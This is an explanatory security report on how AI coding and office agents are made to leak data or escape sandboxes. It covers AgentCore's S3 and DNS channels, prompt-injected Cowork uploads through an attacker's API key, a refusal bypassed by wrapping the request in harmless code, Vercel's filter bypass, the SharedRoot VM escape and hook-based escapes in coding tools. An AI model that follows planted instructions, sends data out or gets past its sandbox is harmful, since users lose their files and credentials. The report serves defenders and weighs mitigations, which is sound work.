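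Sonrai Security built a remote shell using S3. The attacker leaves a command as a file in a bucket, and a program in the sandbox checks the bucket, runs the command and uploads the output. Sonrai says this was trivial to build compared with the DNS version. It also avoids the DNS version's size limit. A single upload can hold gigabytes, so the database that would have needed 6.7 million DNS lookups could be uploaded as one file.

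Gebala had expected theft through S3 to require a role with permission to write to the attacker's bucket, and so recommended narrowing the role. Sonrai's tests show that the code can write to an outside bucket without any role. A narrow role still limits what the attacker can steal from the customer's account, but it doesn't stop data from leaving through S3. It also doesn't protect the file that the user gave the agent to analyse, because that file is already in the sandbox.

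Sonrai doesn't call this a vulnerability, since S3 access is a documented feature that customers asked for. But the documentation can mislead. AWS's *Using Terminal Commands with an execution role* recommends sandbox mode to customers who use S3 and want a session to "remain isolated from the public internet". Anybody can open an AWS account and create a bucket that strangers can write to, so for keeping data in, access to every bucket is not very different from access to the internet.

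Sonrai accepts that a new restriction on buckets might break existing work. An optional list of permitted buckets would avoid this, but AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration* doesn't include one for sandbox mode.

### A network the customer controls

AWS advises customers who need complete isolation to use VPC mode. A virtual private cloud (VPC) is a private network inside AWS whose connections and firewalls the customer manages. AWS added this option on 25 September 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, Browser, and Code Interpreter add support for VPC*, 2025), more than three weeks after BeyondTrust's first report. Before then, customers who needed a fully closed interpreter had no mode to move it to.

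An interpreter in a VPC has no internet access by default. It reaches AWS services through private endpoints, connections that don't cross the internet. A policy on the S3 endpoint can restrict access to named buckets, which blocks the route that Sonrai found for sending data out. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* recommends allowing only the buckets that the work requires.

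Gebala's VPC had no route to the internet, so a connection to google.com timed out, but looking up its address still worked. The VPC's default resolver answers queries about any name, whether or not the machine making the query can connect to it. Gebala didn't send data to a name server of his own, but BeyondTrust had exploited the same weakness. By late April, customers who switched from sandbox mode to the recommended VPC mode and did nothing else were more exposed to leaks through DNS than if they had stayed in sandbox mode.

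In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, a security specialist at Sectigo urged administrators to move critical work to VPC mode immediately but did not mention DNS. BeyondTrust and AWS recommended adding Amazon's DNS Firewall, which checks each name before the resolver answers. Gebala set the firewall to allow only Amazon's own names. When he repeated the test, the lookup of google.com failed.

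| Mode | What it permits | What a hijacked agent could still do | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Any internet address | Send data anywhere, take commands and contact other people's machines | $0.0895 per processor-hour and $0.00945 per gigabyte of memory per hour |
| Sandbox | S3, including strangers' buckets | Upload data to an attacker's bucket and take commands from it | Same as public |
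| VPC, default DNS | Whatever the customer's network allows, plus lookups of any name | Probably send small amounts of data out through lookups | Same, plus about $7 a month for each private endpoint in each zone |
| VPC with DNS Firewall and a bucket policy | Only the names, services and buckets on the customer's lists | Misuse the permitted services | As above, plus $0.60 per million lookups |

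The processor and memory rates come from *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*. AWS doesn't charge different rates for different modes. In one of the page's examples, 30,000 two-minute runs a month cost about $109. AWS lists a private endpoint at $0.01 an hour, and the usual type of S3 endpoint is free. The firewall's price comes from AWS's *Amazon Route 53 pricing*.

AWS also sells firewall rules that try to recognise tunnelling, for about $115 a month. In May 2026 it added rules based on types of threat and website content, according to AWS's *Amazon Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall Adds Threat and Content Domain Categories* (2026). These rules are useful for an agent that must look up many outside names. An interpreter that needs only a few known services is better off with an allowlist, which blocks the attacker's domain even if nothing has identified it as malicious.

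For a small team, the setup work probably matters more than the price. Gebala's first three attempts to run code in the VPC timed out because a firewall rule was missing. His tests of all three modes took about six hours and cost eight cents. The console instructions in AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* list only sandbox and public modes, so someone who follows them may not learn that VPC mode exists.

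A closed VPC also suits Code Interpreter better than AgentCore's hosted browser, because the browser needs internet access. A VPC provides that through a NAT gateway, which forwards outgoing traffic. AWS's *Amazon VPC* lists the gateway at $0.045 an hour, about $32 a month, plus a charge for data. Once the gateway is in place, the customer has to decide which sites the browser may contact.

The security company Upwind found that data could leave even a carefully closed VPC through AgentCore's management functions. When someone configures an agent in Runtime to accept logins from an outside identity provider, AWS's servers contact the web address given for that provider. An attacker can put stolen data in that address. The request starts in AWS's network, so it doesn't pass through the customer's firewalls. Each request can carry about five kilobytes, more than enough for a set of credentials.

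Upwind also found a way to send commands in through a related function, which AWS closed on 27 April 2026. AWS considers the outgoing request normal behaviour and has left it in place. The attack requires permission to create or update agents in Runtime. AWS doesn't grant that permission by default, and an interpreter that analyses spreadsheets doesn't need it. Restricting the permission makes the attack harder, but Upwind warns that this doesn't eliminate the risk.

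### Roles chosen for a closed machine

If Unit 42 is right that the label "sandbox" led customers to attach powerful roles, this was probably the label's most harmful effect. Suppose a firm wants an agent to analyse spreadsheets that its customers upload. If its engineers use public mode, they know a hijacked agent could send data anywhere, so they create a role that can read only the bucket of spreadsheets. In sandbox mode, they believe no data can leave, so they reuse an existing role that can read every bucket and stored password.

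In public mode, a hijacking exposes the spreadsheets. Before April 2026, the same hijacking could have done more damage in sandbox mode, the setting that looked safer, because it could have exposed everything the firm stored in those buckets, along with its passwords. The attacker's connection would have been much slower, but a few dozen lookups would have been enough to steal the role's credentials.

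An interpreter can also get a role with broad permissions without anyone intending it. BeyondTrust reports that Code Interpreter, Runtime and Gateway can all use a role written for AgentCore, though they need different permissions. Gateway, for example, may need to read stored passwords, but an interpreter doesn't. The starter toolkit's account-wide default role could read every S3 bucket and every stored secret, and had full access to DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. BeyondTrust found the same role in other published examples for Code Interpreter.

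AWS has since corrected its description of sandbox mode and blocked the DNS lookups, but neither change reduces the permissions of roles that customers attached earlier. Interpreters with those roles can still upload data to an S3 bucket that someone else owns. Customers should give these interpreters only the permissions they would accept in public mode.

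## Claude Cowork's approved addresses: files uploaded to an attacker's account

Anthropic's own service gave attackers a way out of Claude Cowork's sandbox, much as strangers' S3 buckets did with AgentCore's. Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026 as a research preview for people who don't write software. The user gives Claude a folder, and Claude can then sort downloads, edit documents or build a spreadsheet from the files in it (Security Boulevard, *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*, 2026). Code that Claude wrote ran in a VM on the user's computer, and the VM could contact only a short list of approved addresses.

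Two days after the release, the security firm PromptArmor published a way to get files out through one of those addresses.

### A loan estimate leaves the VM

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a demonstration in which a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files and uploads a Word document found online. The document is disguised as a skill, a file that tells Claude how to do a particular kind of work, and contains a passage in white type too small to see. The user then asks Cowork to analyse the property files using the skill.

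Claude reads the hidden passage along with the rest. The passage contains an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account and an instruction to use that key to upload the largest file in the folder. Claude uploads the file without asking for approval. In the test, the file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Once it was in the attacker's account, the attacker could ask Claude questions about it.

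This version of the attack targeted Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model. Claude Opus 4.5 resists planted instructions better, but it followed them in a second test. A developer building an AI tool uploaded a malicious guide, and Cowork then sent customer records to the attacker's account. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model, so the tests show that data could be stolen this way but not how often an attack would have worked.

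The attack did not break the VM's isolation. Anthropic had given the VM access only to the folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder, and the user's credentials stayed outside it. Attackers in most of the earlier cases wanted a key that belonged to the victim, but this attacker supplied their own, so hiding the victim's keys did not prevent the upload.

Deleting the VM would not have recovered the loan estimate. Unusually, Anthropic ran the service that received the stolen file, so it could in principle have traced the upload and closed the attacker's account, but only if somebody had noticed the theft.

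### The same route in October 2025

Rehberger found this route before Cowork existed, in the containers where Claude's chat service runs code. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a default network setting named "Package managers only". Despite the name, the first address on the setting's published list of approved addresses was Anthropic's own API.

Rehberger prepared a document that made Claude copy the user's most recent chat into a file and upload it to Rehberger's account. An attacker could upload up to 30 megabytes at a time, repeatedly. The attack worked on the first try, but then Claude kept refusing, apparently because an API key in a document looked suspicious. Rehberger overcame the refusals by surrounding the request with harmless code.

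Anthropic closed his report of 25 October within an hour, saying it concerned model safety and was out of scope. Five days later it said such reports were in scope and that it had made a process error. The route was still open when Cowork launched, eleven weeks after the report.

Until then Anthropic had relied largely on users to notice trouble. It advised them to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor pointed out that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect non-programmers to recognise such actions. Anthropic later wrote that a non-technical office worker likewise shouldn't be expected to judge shell commands in approval requests. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via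 Prompt Injection* reported that, after the demonstration, the company acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's VM.

### What the filter checked

A request to a web service has a destination and contents. The contents include the function the program is calling, any data it is sending, and usually a key that identifies an account. Cowork's filter checked the destination, and it let the upload through because the address was api.anthropic.com, which Cowork had to contact to work.

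Anthropic's servers couldn't have detected the upload from the request either. The request contained a valid key and a file, and a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's program.

Anthropic had put its API on the allowlist so that Cowork could use the model, but this also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. The company had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Because of the Cowork attack, it now advises treating each entry as a "capability grant" covering every function at that address.

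People usually build an allowlist from the companies they trust, but a trustworthy company can have dishonest customers. Cowork's users had good reason to trust Anthropic with their files, since they were already sending them to Claude. Approving Anthropic's address also allowed uploads to an attacker's account there.

### A filter that checks the account

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy inside the VM that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the VM's own session token, so it rejects an upload made with an attacker's key. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix in October 2025, which was to restrict the sandbox to the logged-in user's account.

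The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. Without this rule, an attacker might have been able to put stolen data in that address and have Anthropic's servers deliver it, much as Upwind did with AWS's servers.

Anthropic put the proxy in the VM because a request's origin can be identified only there. The drawback is that this puts the proxy close to the code it restricts. Anthropic says two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if an attacker gained full control of the VM, because they are outside the guest's kernel. The proxy is inside the guest, so it is presumably more exposed.

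Other designs put this control outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's OpenShell removes any key the agent has attached to a model request and then adds the real one, according to the company's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys*. An attacker's key would therefore never reach the model provider. Until 30 November 2026, however, Docker's credential broker could send a developer's real key to an attacker's server because it didn't recheck approved destinations, as SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports.

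Anthropic concluded that newly written components deserve the most suspicion. The hypervisor and kernel-level filters across its products had been dependable, but the proxy it built itself had failed. An earlier bug in Anthropic's open-source sandbox software supports this conclusion. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, the software did not properly enforce its network restrictions if the list of allowed addresses was empty. A developer who left the list empty to block everything might have left the network open.

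The fix for Cowork covers one address. Rehberger warned that other entries on the default list for Claude's code containers, which included package managers and GitHub, might allow similar uploads.

### Credentials sent at an employee's request

A filter on outgoing traffic is also the main defence when the user pastes in the instructions, rather than the agent reading them in a hidden passage. In Anthropic's exercise of February 2026, an employee pasted a prompt from a colleague's friendly email into Claude Code. Claude encoded a file of AWS credentials and sent it out in 24 of 25 runs. The figure measures how reliably Claude carried out this one prompt, not how many employees would fall for the email.

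The defences trained into the model, and the classifiers around it, compare an instruction with what the user wants. If a user asks for hotel prices and a web page contains a request for a password file, a classifier can detect the conflict. When the user pastes the instruction, these defences have no conflict to detect, because the pasted text is the only evidence of what the user wants. Anthropic argues that a human contractor who received the same script would have done the same. This is perhaps generous to Claude, since a careful contractor might have asked why a set-up routine needed to send cloud keys to a stranger's server.

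Anthropic says of the Cowork attack, too, that the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. That is less convincing here, because white text containing a stranger's API key is unusual, and Claude had refused several of Rehberger's attempts, apparently for that reason. But an attacker who can keep rewording the document needs only one version that works.

Anthropic considers the environment the only defence that works against the pasted prompt. A limit on outgoing traffic would have blocked the transmission regardless of intent, and a limit on file access would have kept the credentials out of reach. By default, Claude Code's own sandbox limits outgoing traffic but doesn't provide that limit on file access. In Cowork, a credentials file would normally be outside the folder the user shares.

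After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it. Somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so staff added a distinctive string of text to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### A flaw in Vercel's filter

In both Cowork and the exercise, data left through permitted connections. Vercel, a web-hosting company, had a different problem with the filter in Vercel Sandbox, its service for running untrusted code in microVMs.

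Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* explains that an encrypted connection begins with the site's name, sent unencrypted. The filter compares that name with the allowlist and normally passes the rest without decrypting it. It therefore can't see which account a request uses, and Vercel warns that allowing a domain can let data out unless the customer also restricts permissions or sessions there. A program can also give an approved name at the start and ask for a different site inside the encrypted part, and some servers that host many sites will accept this. For that reason, Vercel recommends approving narrow addresses that don't share their servers with other people's sites.

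On 12 October 2026, the security startup AIR published a way to bypass the filter without an account at the approved site. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that code in the sandbox could present a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. When that server processed the certificate, it contacted a server controlled by the attacker and sent the stolen data with the request. The sandbox never connected to the attacker's server, so the filter recorded no violation.

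This is harder to plan for than the Cowork attack, because a customer can find out whether a site accepts uploads from strangers but will rarely know how its servers process certificates. The method works only if an approved server handles certificates this way, though.

AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said that Vercel had asked for time because it was unclear how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, which seemed to be longstanding, but couldn't rule it out. Vercel had offered a $1 million reward pool to people who could break the sandbox's boundary, in a programme due to close by 1 September, six weeks before AIR published.

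### Five approved addresses

Suppose a firm uses an agent to turn sales records into a monthly report. The agent's sandbox can contact five addresses, all belonging to companies the firm trusts. Since the Cowork attack, the firm also has to check whether the agent could send the records to a stranger's account at any of those companies.

| Approved address | Can a stranger's account receive data? | A narrower rule |
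|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes, if it accepts files or messages under any valid key | Admit only the firm's own key or session token |
| Code host | Yes. A stranger can create a repository and supply a token for writing to it | Allow only downloads from the firm's own repositories |
| Package registry | Usually. Public registries let almost anyone publish a package, which can contain any data | Allow downloads only, and only during set-up |
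| File storage | Yes. A stranger can create a storage bucket that accepts the upload | Allow one named bucket |
| Company site | Only if outsiders can register or post there | Allow only the pages the task needs |

It is easy to overlook that a package registry also accepts uploads, because most programs only download from it. Python's main registry takes uploads at a separate address, so a firm can block them by leaving that address off the list, although an entry that covers all of the registry's subdomains would still allow them. The main JavaScript registry uses one address for both uploads and downloads, so the filter has to examine the type of request.

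The company's own site may be the safest address to approve, but it can still leak data if it has a shop where customers can register. An attacker can open a customer account and plant the login in a document that the agent will read. The agent then logs in as that customer and saves the company's sales records in the delivery notes, where the attacker can read them. This is the same method as the Cowork attack, but on a server the company owns.

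The firm can shorten the list before it writes any detailed rules. If the program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox, the code inside may not need access to the model provider. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, recommends changing the permissions as the work proceeds. The firm could allow the code host and the registry while it installs known software, and remove both before the agent opens a document from outside. It could then allow the storage bucket just long enough to save the report. This takes some planning, and an agent that needs another package partway through will have to stop.

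For the addresses that remain, the filter can enforce a rule about accounts only if it decrypts and reads the request. Such a rule is easy to get wrong. In Vercel's system, a customer can have the firewall add the firm's key to requests for one part of a site. Requests for other parts still go through with whatever key the program supplied, so an attacker's key gets through, as it did in Cowork, unless the customer adds a final rule that rejects those requests.

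The firm's own accounts also need limits, since a hijacked agent can leak the sales records through them. The filter has to cover DNS too, because data left AgentCore's sandbox that way. Vercel warns that if a customer approves only IP address ranges and no domain names, the sandbox can still look up any domain name.

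## Claude Cowork's shared file system: from the virtual machine to the whole Mac

PromptArmor's attack on Cowork took files only from the folder the user had connected. On 23 July 2026 the security firm Accomplish AI disclosed an attack it named SharedRoot, which reached files all over the user's Mac even though Claude's code ran in a VM that had seemed to protect them. Cowork had connected the VM to the Mac's entire file system and relied on the guest operating system to hide most of it.

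### One folder or the whole disk

A VM has its own simulated disk, so programs in the guest normally can't access the host's files. To share some of them, the host runs a file service. When a program in the guest opens a shared file, the guest's kernel passes the request to this service, which opens the real file and returns its contents. The shared files appear in the guest as an ordinary folder, at a location called the mount point. A change on one side soon appears on the other, without anyone copying files. Cowork uses VirtioFS, a file-sharing system designed for VMs.

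Suppose a user wants Claude to work on a folder called Reports. The host's file service can share only that folder. If it does, an attacker who takes over the whole guest can get only the files in Reports from the host, because the host controls which of its files the guest can access.

The file service can also share the entire disk and rely on the guest to hide everything except Reports. The guest attaches the disk at a mount point that only its administrator account, root, can open, then makes Reports visible to the agent's ordinary account. To the agent, this looks the same as the first arrangement. But the host will now answer a request for any file on the disk, and only the guest's kernel prevents the agent from requesting files outside Reports.

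Cowork may have shared the disk this way for convenience. Users can add folders during a task, and a guest that already has the whole disk only has to expose another part of it. Pluto Security, which reverse-engineered the Mac version, found that Claude could ask for a folder during a session and that Cowork mounted it as soon as the user approved.

### What ran in the VM and what didn't

In March 2026 Felix, an Anthropic engineer, explained on the forum Hacker News why Cowork used a VM. Claude needed a computer to write and run its own scripts on, and Anthropic preferred that it not be the user's. Felix also said a VM gave "hard guarantees at the boundary" that other kinds of sandbox didn't match.

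According to Pluto Security, the VM ran Ubuntu Linux with four processor cores and 4 GB of memory. Each session had its own ordinary user account, but the service that managed the sessions ran as root, with several of Linux's optional protections turned off. Pluto Security concluded that the VM itself was the security boundary and that little inside it would hold back an attacker.

That is a reasonable design if everything valuable is outside the VM. Anthropic said it kept the protections inside the VM minimal because the outer layers provided most of the security.

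Some parts of Cowork ran outside the VM from the start, and others moved out later. Claude operates the desktop on the Mac itself. It can browse through an optional extension in the user's own Chrome, with the user's cookies and logged-in accounts. By May 2026 Anthropic had also moved the agent loop to the host, because Cowork became unusable whenever the VM failed to start. Claude's file tools now run on the host too, where the app checks requests against the connected folders. Shell commands and code that Claude writes still run in the VM.

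Anthropic said that moving the loop had little effect on security because the VM still controlled which files that code could reach, but SharedRoot defeated this control.

### How the agent reached the Mac's files

Accomplish AI's researchers connected a folder to a new Cowork session and sent one short message. The agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac "with no permission prompt anywhere", according to the firm's Oren Yomtov, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*.

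The attack combined the shared disk with a known flaw in the Linux kernel. The flaw let the agent switch from its ordinary account to root, and root could open the mount point where the Mac's file system was attached. The CyberSec Guru's *Claude Cowork Sandbox Escape Lets AI Agent Break Out of Linux VM* describes the layers involved:

| Layer | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account in the guest | Keep the agent away from anything reserved for root | Failed because of the kernel flaw |
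| Filter on requests to the kernel | Limit which kernel functions the agent's programs can use | Left the flawed code within reach |
| Namespaces, which give each session its own view of the system | Separate sessions from one another | Gave the agent a privilege it needed to reach the flawed code |
| Mount point reserved for root | Hide the Mac's files | Gave no protection once the agent was root |
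| Hypervisor | Separate the guest from the host | Held |
| The user's account on the Mac | Protect system files and other people's files | Held |

Anthropic had configured Apple's virtualisation software to give the guest a writable view of the disk, and the software worked as configured. Neither the hypervisor nor macOS was broken, so a stronger hypervisor would have made no difference to SharedRoot. Hypervisors can also fail, as Dinaburg, of the security firm Trail of Bits, found in August 2026 when a cyber-capable model broke out of an ordinary VM.

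Once past these layers, the agent could open any file that the logged-in user could. On a developer's Mac, these files often include SSH keys, cloud credentials, private code and the settings files of command-line tools. Passwords in the Mac's keychain were presumably safer, because macOS encrypts them. The agent did not gain administrator rights, but most people's valuable files belong to their own account.

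An attacker would still have had to get the stolen files past Cowork's network filter. With write access to the Mac, the attacker might have bypassed the filter by writing files that the Mac itself later runs.

The researchers sent the message themselves, so the test shows what a hijacked agent could reach but not how often a planted instruction would lead Claude to carry out the attack. SOCRadar found no confirmed use of SharedRoot in a real attack. It also noted that the attack required, among other things, a local session and a guest with the vulnerable kernel.

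### Anthropic's account in May

Anthropic had described Cowork's file access differently in a post on 25 May, two months before the disclosure. It wrote that the VM mounted the user's chosen workspace and the .claude settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". Anthropic said that a compromised Claude could damage the workspace, but that the architecture was meant to keep it from reaching anything else until the user added connectors to other services.

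At least two explanations could reconcile this with SharedRoot. Anthropic was describing the first version of Cowork and may have later changed how the VM shared files, perhaps when it moved the agent loop. Or "visible" may have meant visible to the agent's ordinary account. In that case, the sentence was accurate until the agent became root, but badly misleading about what a hijacked agent could reach. A security team that relied on it would have expected a hijacked agent to reach only one folder, when it could reach everything the user's account could.

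Once an attacker has root in the guest VM, the barrier around the Mac's disk fails, as do other protections, even though the disk holds far more to protect than the VM does.

It is unclear whether Anthropic later revised the post. A July summary by InfoQ (2026) still described the original design as mounting only a selected workspace. Anthropic's June support page, *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, described the VM as "isolated from the host operating system by the platform's hypervisor". In October, after SharedRoot, its *Claude Cowork architecture overview* used the same words for local sessions. Both pages are correct about the hypervisor, but neither explains how the Mac's files enter the VM.

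### Whether anyone patched it

Accomplish AI reported SharedRoot to Anthropic before publishing it. Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a label companies commonly give to reports they don't intend to treat as vulnerabilities.

Press accounts disagreed about whether the vulnerability had been patched. The disagreement seems to come from The Hacker News, which reported the details first. Wynne's *There is a sandbox escape vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Cowork* quotes its statement that about 500,000 macOS users were affected "prior to it being patched", and 9to5Mac repeated this. Yet The Next Web cites the same outlet as saying that Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* also says that no specific patch appeared.

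SharedRoot had two causes: a Linux kernel flaw and Cowork's shared disk. According to Techzine, a patch for the kernel flaw came out in mid-June, more than a month before the disclosure. Anthropic released no specific fix for the shared disk, but its next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default instead of in the local VM.

Patching the guest's kernel would have blocked the route that Accomplish AI used. But researchers regularly find new Linux flaws that give an ordinary account root access, and while the whole disk stays attached, the next one could expose the Mac again.

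Accomplish AI estimates that 500,000 people ran local sessions on a Mac before the change and so might have been vulnerable. The estimate is not a count of people who were attacked.

The firm advised users who stayed with local sessions to change the guest's kernel settings, restrict file sharing and protect the mount more strictly. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* likewise reported that local users had to secure their own configurations. This is a lot to ask of people whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge a shell command, especially since Anthropic supplied the VM.

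Anthropic had rejected another report about Cowork's VM a few months earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how the security firm Armadin ran commands as root in the Windows version's sandbox and removed its network restrictions. Armadin reported this on 20 March. Four days later, Anthropic answered that the report did not qualify because the attacker would already need to be running code on the host. That objection to Armadin's attack is fair, since such an attacker can usually read the user's files without Cowork. It doesn't apply to SharedRoot, which began inside the VM with the agent that the VM was supposed to contain.

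### Files in a cloud session

By October 2026 Anthropic had restricted local sessions to existing desktop deployments. On its Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users had started on their own device before 6 October still ran locally. Everyone else's tasks ran on Anthropic's servers in a temporary sandbox, which Anthropic destroyed when the session ended.

A cloud session has no direct connection to the user's disk. If Claude needs a local file, it sends a request to the Claude app on the user's computer. The app checks that the file is in a connected folder and that the user's permissions allow the action. An agent that became root in the cloud sandbox would still have to go through these checks, because they run on the user's computer. It also couldn't reach that computer while the app was closed.

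This resembles the safer way of sharing a folder, in which the host controls which files are shared. A mistake in the app's checks could still expose other files, and a hijacked agent could misuse everything in the folders the user has connected. The user also loses some privacy, because local files that Claude opens are now processed on Anthropic's servers.

### Choosing how to share a folder

Accomplish AI recommended that Cowork mount only the folders a user had connected, and make them read-only where possible. Anthropic offers three modes for a folder in Cowork, which are read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. A user can also give the agent a copy. Each choice prevents different damage:

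| Choice | What a hijacked agent can still do | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | Read, change and delete every file | None at first |
| Write without deletion | Read every file and change its contents | Someone has to remove unwanted files |
| Read-only | Read every file and try to send it out | The agent has to save its results elsewhere |
| Separate copy | Read the copy and ruin it | The user has to move the results back |

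Suppose a bookkeeper has a folder of 300 receipts and wants a summary of the 12 from March. With full write access, a hijacked agent could delete or alter all 300. Blocking deletion might help less than expected, because an agent that can still edit a receipt may be able to replace its contents with nonsense. Read-only access protects the originals from deletion and editing, but the agent can still read all 300 and leak them through an approved address.

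If the bookkeeper copies the 12 receipts into a new folder and shares only that folder, the agent can't reach the other 288. Any changes also stay in the copy until the bookkeeper brings them back. But copying takes extra work, especially when a task needs files from many places, and the copy goes out of date if someone changes an original.

These limits are reliable only if the host enforces them. If Cowork's host had shared the Mac's disk as read-only, SharedRoot could have read the user's keys but not changed any files. If the guest alone had marked the disk as read-only, an attacker with root could probably have removed the restriction.

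Companies can also limit which folders employees may connect. In its documentation for Claude Desktop on third-party platforms, Anthropic tells administrators to list working folders and leave out the home folder, which holds SSH keys and files that run when a command line opens. Read-only mode wouldn't make the home folder safe, because Claude could still read the keys. The mode also blocks changes only in Cowork, so Claude could still change a listed home folder in a coding session.

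A folder can contain a symbolic link, which is a small file that points to another location, possibly outside the folder. Programs that open the link usually end up at that location. Suppose the Reports folder contains a link called "archive" that leads to the user's home folder. A program that checks only the written path will approve a file in Reports/archive because the path is inside Reports. The operating system then follows the link and opens a file in the home folder.

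Anthropic's solution is to resolve links before checking the path, so that the check applies to the file's real location. This also catches paths that use two dots to leave a folder. The program must then open the same file it checked, because an attacker who can replace a folder with a link between the check and the opening could otherwise redirect the program to another file.

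## Workspace files, persistent volumes and clipboards: effects that outlast or leave the sandbox

An attack can escape a sandbox that confines an agent to one folder, because programs on the host open the files in that folder. The security firm Pillar Security spent several months testing this on four coding tools: the code editor Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or accepted as safe, rather than breaking the sandbox directly.

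### How a settings file became a command

A hook is a command that a program runs automatically at a set moment. Claude Code, for example, can run one whenever the agent finishes a turn, which is useful for tidying or testing new code. Cursor accepted hook settings in Claude Code's format as well as its own. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, used this to get a command out of Cursor's sandbox:

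1. Cohen asks the agent to create a short script and a settings file in the project folder. The sandbox allows this, since writing project files is the agent's job.
2. The settings file registers the script as a hook for the end of the turn.
3. The agent finishes, and Cursor's hook engine, which runs outside the sandbox, reads the file.
4. The hook engine runs the script with the user's permissions and doesn't ask for approval.

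The script only opened Calculator, but it could have copied the user's keys. Cohen gave the agent its instructions directly. The same text could be planted in a set-up guide that the agent reads, but Cohen reports no success rate for planted instructions. An attacker may not even need the agent, because a malicious project could contain the settings file from the start, according to *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

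Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0. For such flaws, Cohen suggests that the editor either ask for approval, naming the command and the file it came from, or run hooks inside the agent's own sandbox. The sandbox is the better choice because people readily approve requests.

Claude Code used to read a project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a hook in a downloaded project ran before the user had agreed to anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that used this flaw. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads those settings.

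### Too many files to block by name

Project files that can start a program include hooks, build files, editor tasks and the settings of AI tools, according to Docker, whose sandboxes can let an agent edit the user's real project folder. Many of these run during ordinary work, when a developer commits code or opens the project.

Cursor's history shows why such files are hard to protect one at a time. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records a February case in which a hijacked agent could write to the settings of Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. Cursor fixed that in version 2.5. Pillar also found that an agent could create a Git folder under a name that Cursor's path rules did not recognise. In another Pillar finding, the agent replaced a project's copy of Python. An editor extension then ran the replacement outside the sandbox, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-73217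 Detail* (2026).

Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, points out that the list of dangerous files grows as tools adopt each other's formats, and that nobody is responsible for the whole list. The problem extends beyond code editors. In the desktop agent OpenClaw, a settings file in the workspace could determine which hook code the program loaded (OSV, *GHSA-3qpv-xf3v-mm45*, 2026).

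### The vendors' responses

| What Pillar used | Tool | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hook in a settings file | Cursor | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Git folder under another name | Cursor | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Replaced copy of Python | Cursor | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Git command that Codex trusted by name | Codex | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity bug |
| Docker's control socket | Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | Cursor fixed it, and the other two did not treat it as a vulnerability |
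| Editor task that runs when the project opens | Antigravity | Google downgraded it as difficult to exploit |
| Sandbox rules that allow whatever they don't forbid | Antigravity | Google downgraded it as difficult to exploit |

The Docker finding differs from the pattern because the agent didn't have to wait for another program to pick up a file. It could act through Docker, which runs outside the sandbox and can reach the user's home folder. This required network access, which users of Cursor and Codex have to turn on. Lisichkin sent nearly the same report to the Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI teams (*One Docker socket to rule them all*, 2026). Cursor changed its product. OpenAI paid for the report and agreed that the behaviour was unintended, but classed it as informational because Codex's current permissions block such sockets unless the user allows them. The Gemini CLI team replied that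 its documentation already explained the risk.

OpenAI's answer is reasonable if the default works as described. The Gemini CLI team's answer is weaker because a user who turns on network access to install a package has little reason to think of Docker.

Google held that exploiting the Antigravity findings would require an attacker to trick the user or get them to trust a project containing planted instructions. But developers routinely download and trust strangers' projects, and a sandbox exists largely to protect them when one is malicious. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports patches from three vendors, whereas Pillar's posts record fixes only from Cursor and OpenAI.

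Google may have separately dealt with part of the problem in Antigravity 2.1.1, released on 22 June 2026. According to a reply to Erick_Joseph in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the agent in strict mode now needs the user's confirmation before it touches the folder that holds editor tasks. The reply doesn't mention Pillar, and users who haven't turned on strict mode don't get this protection.

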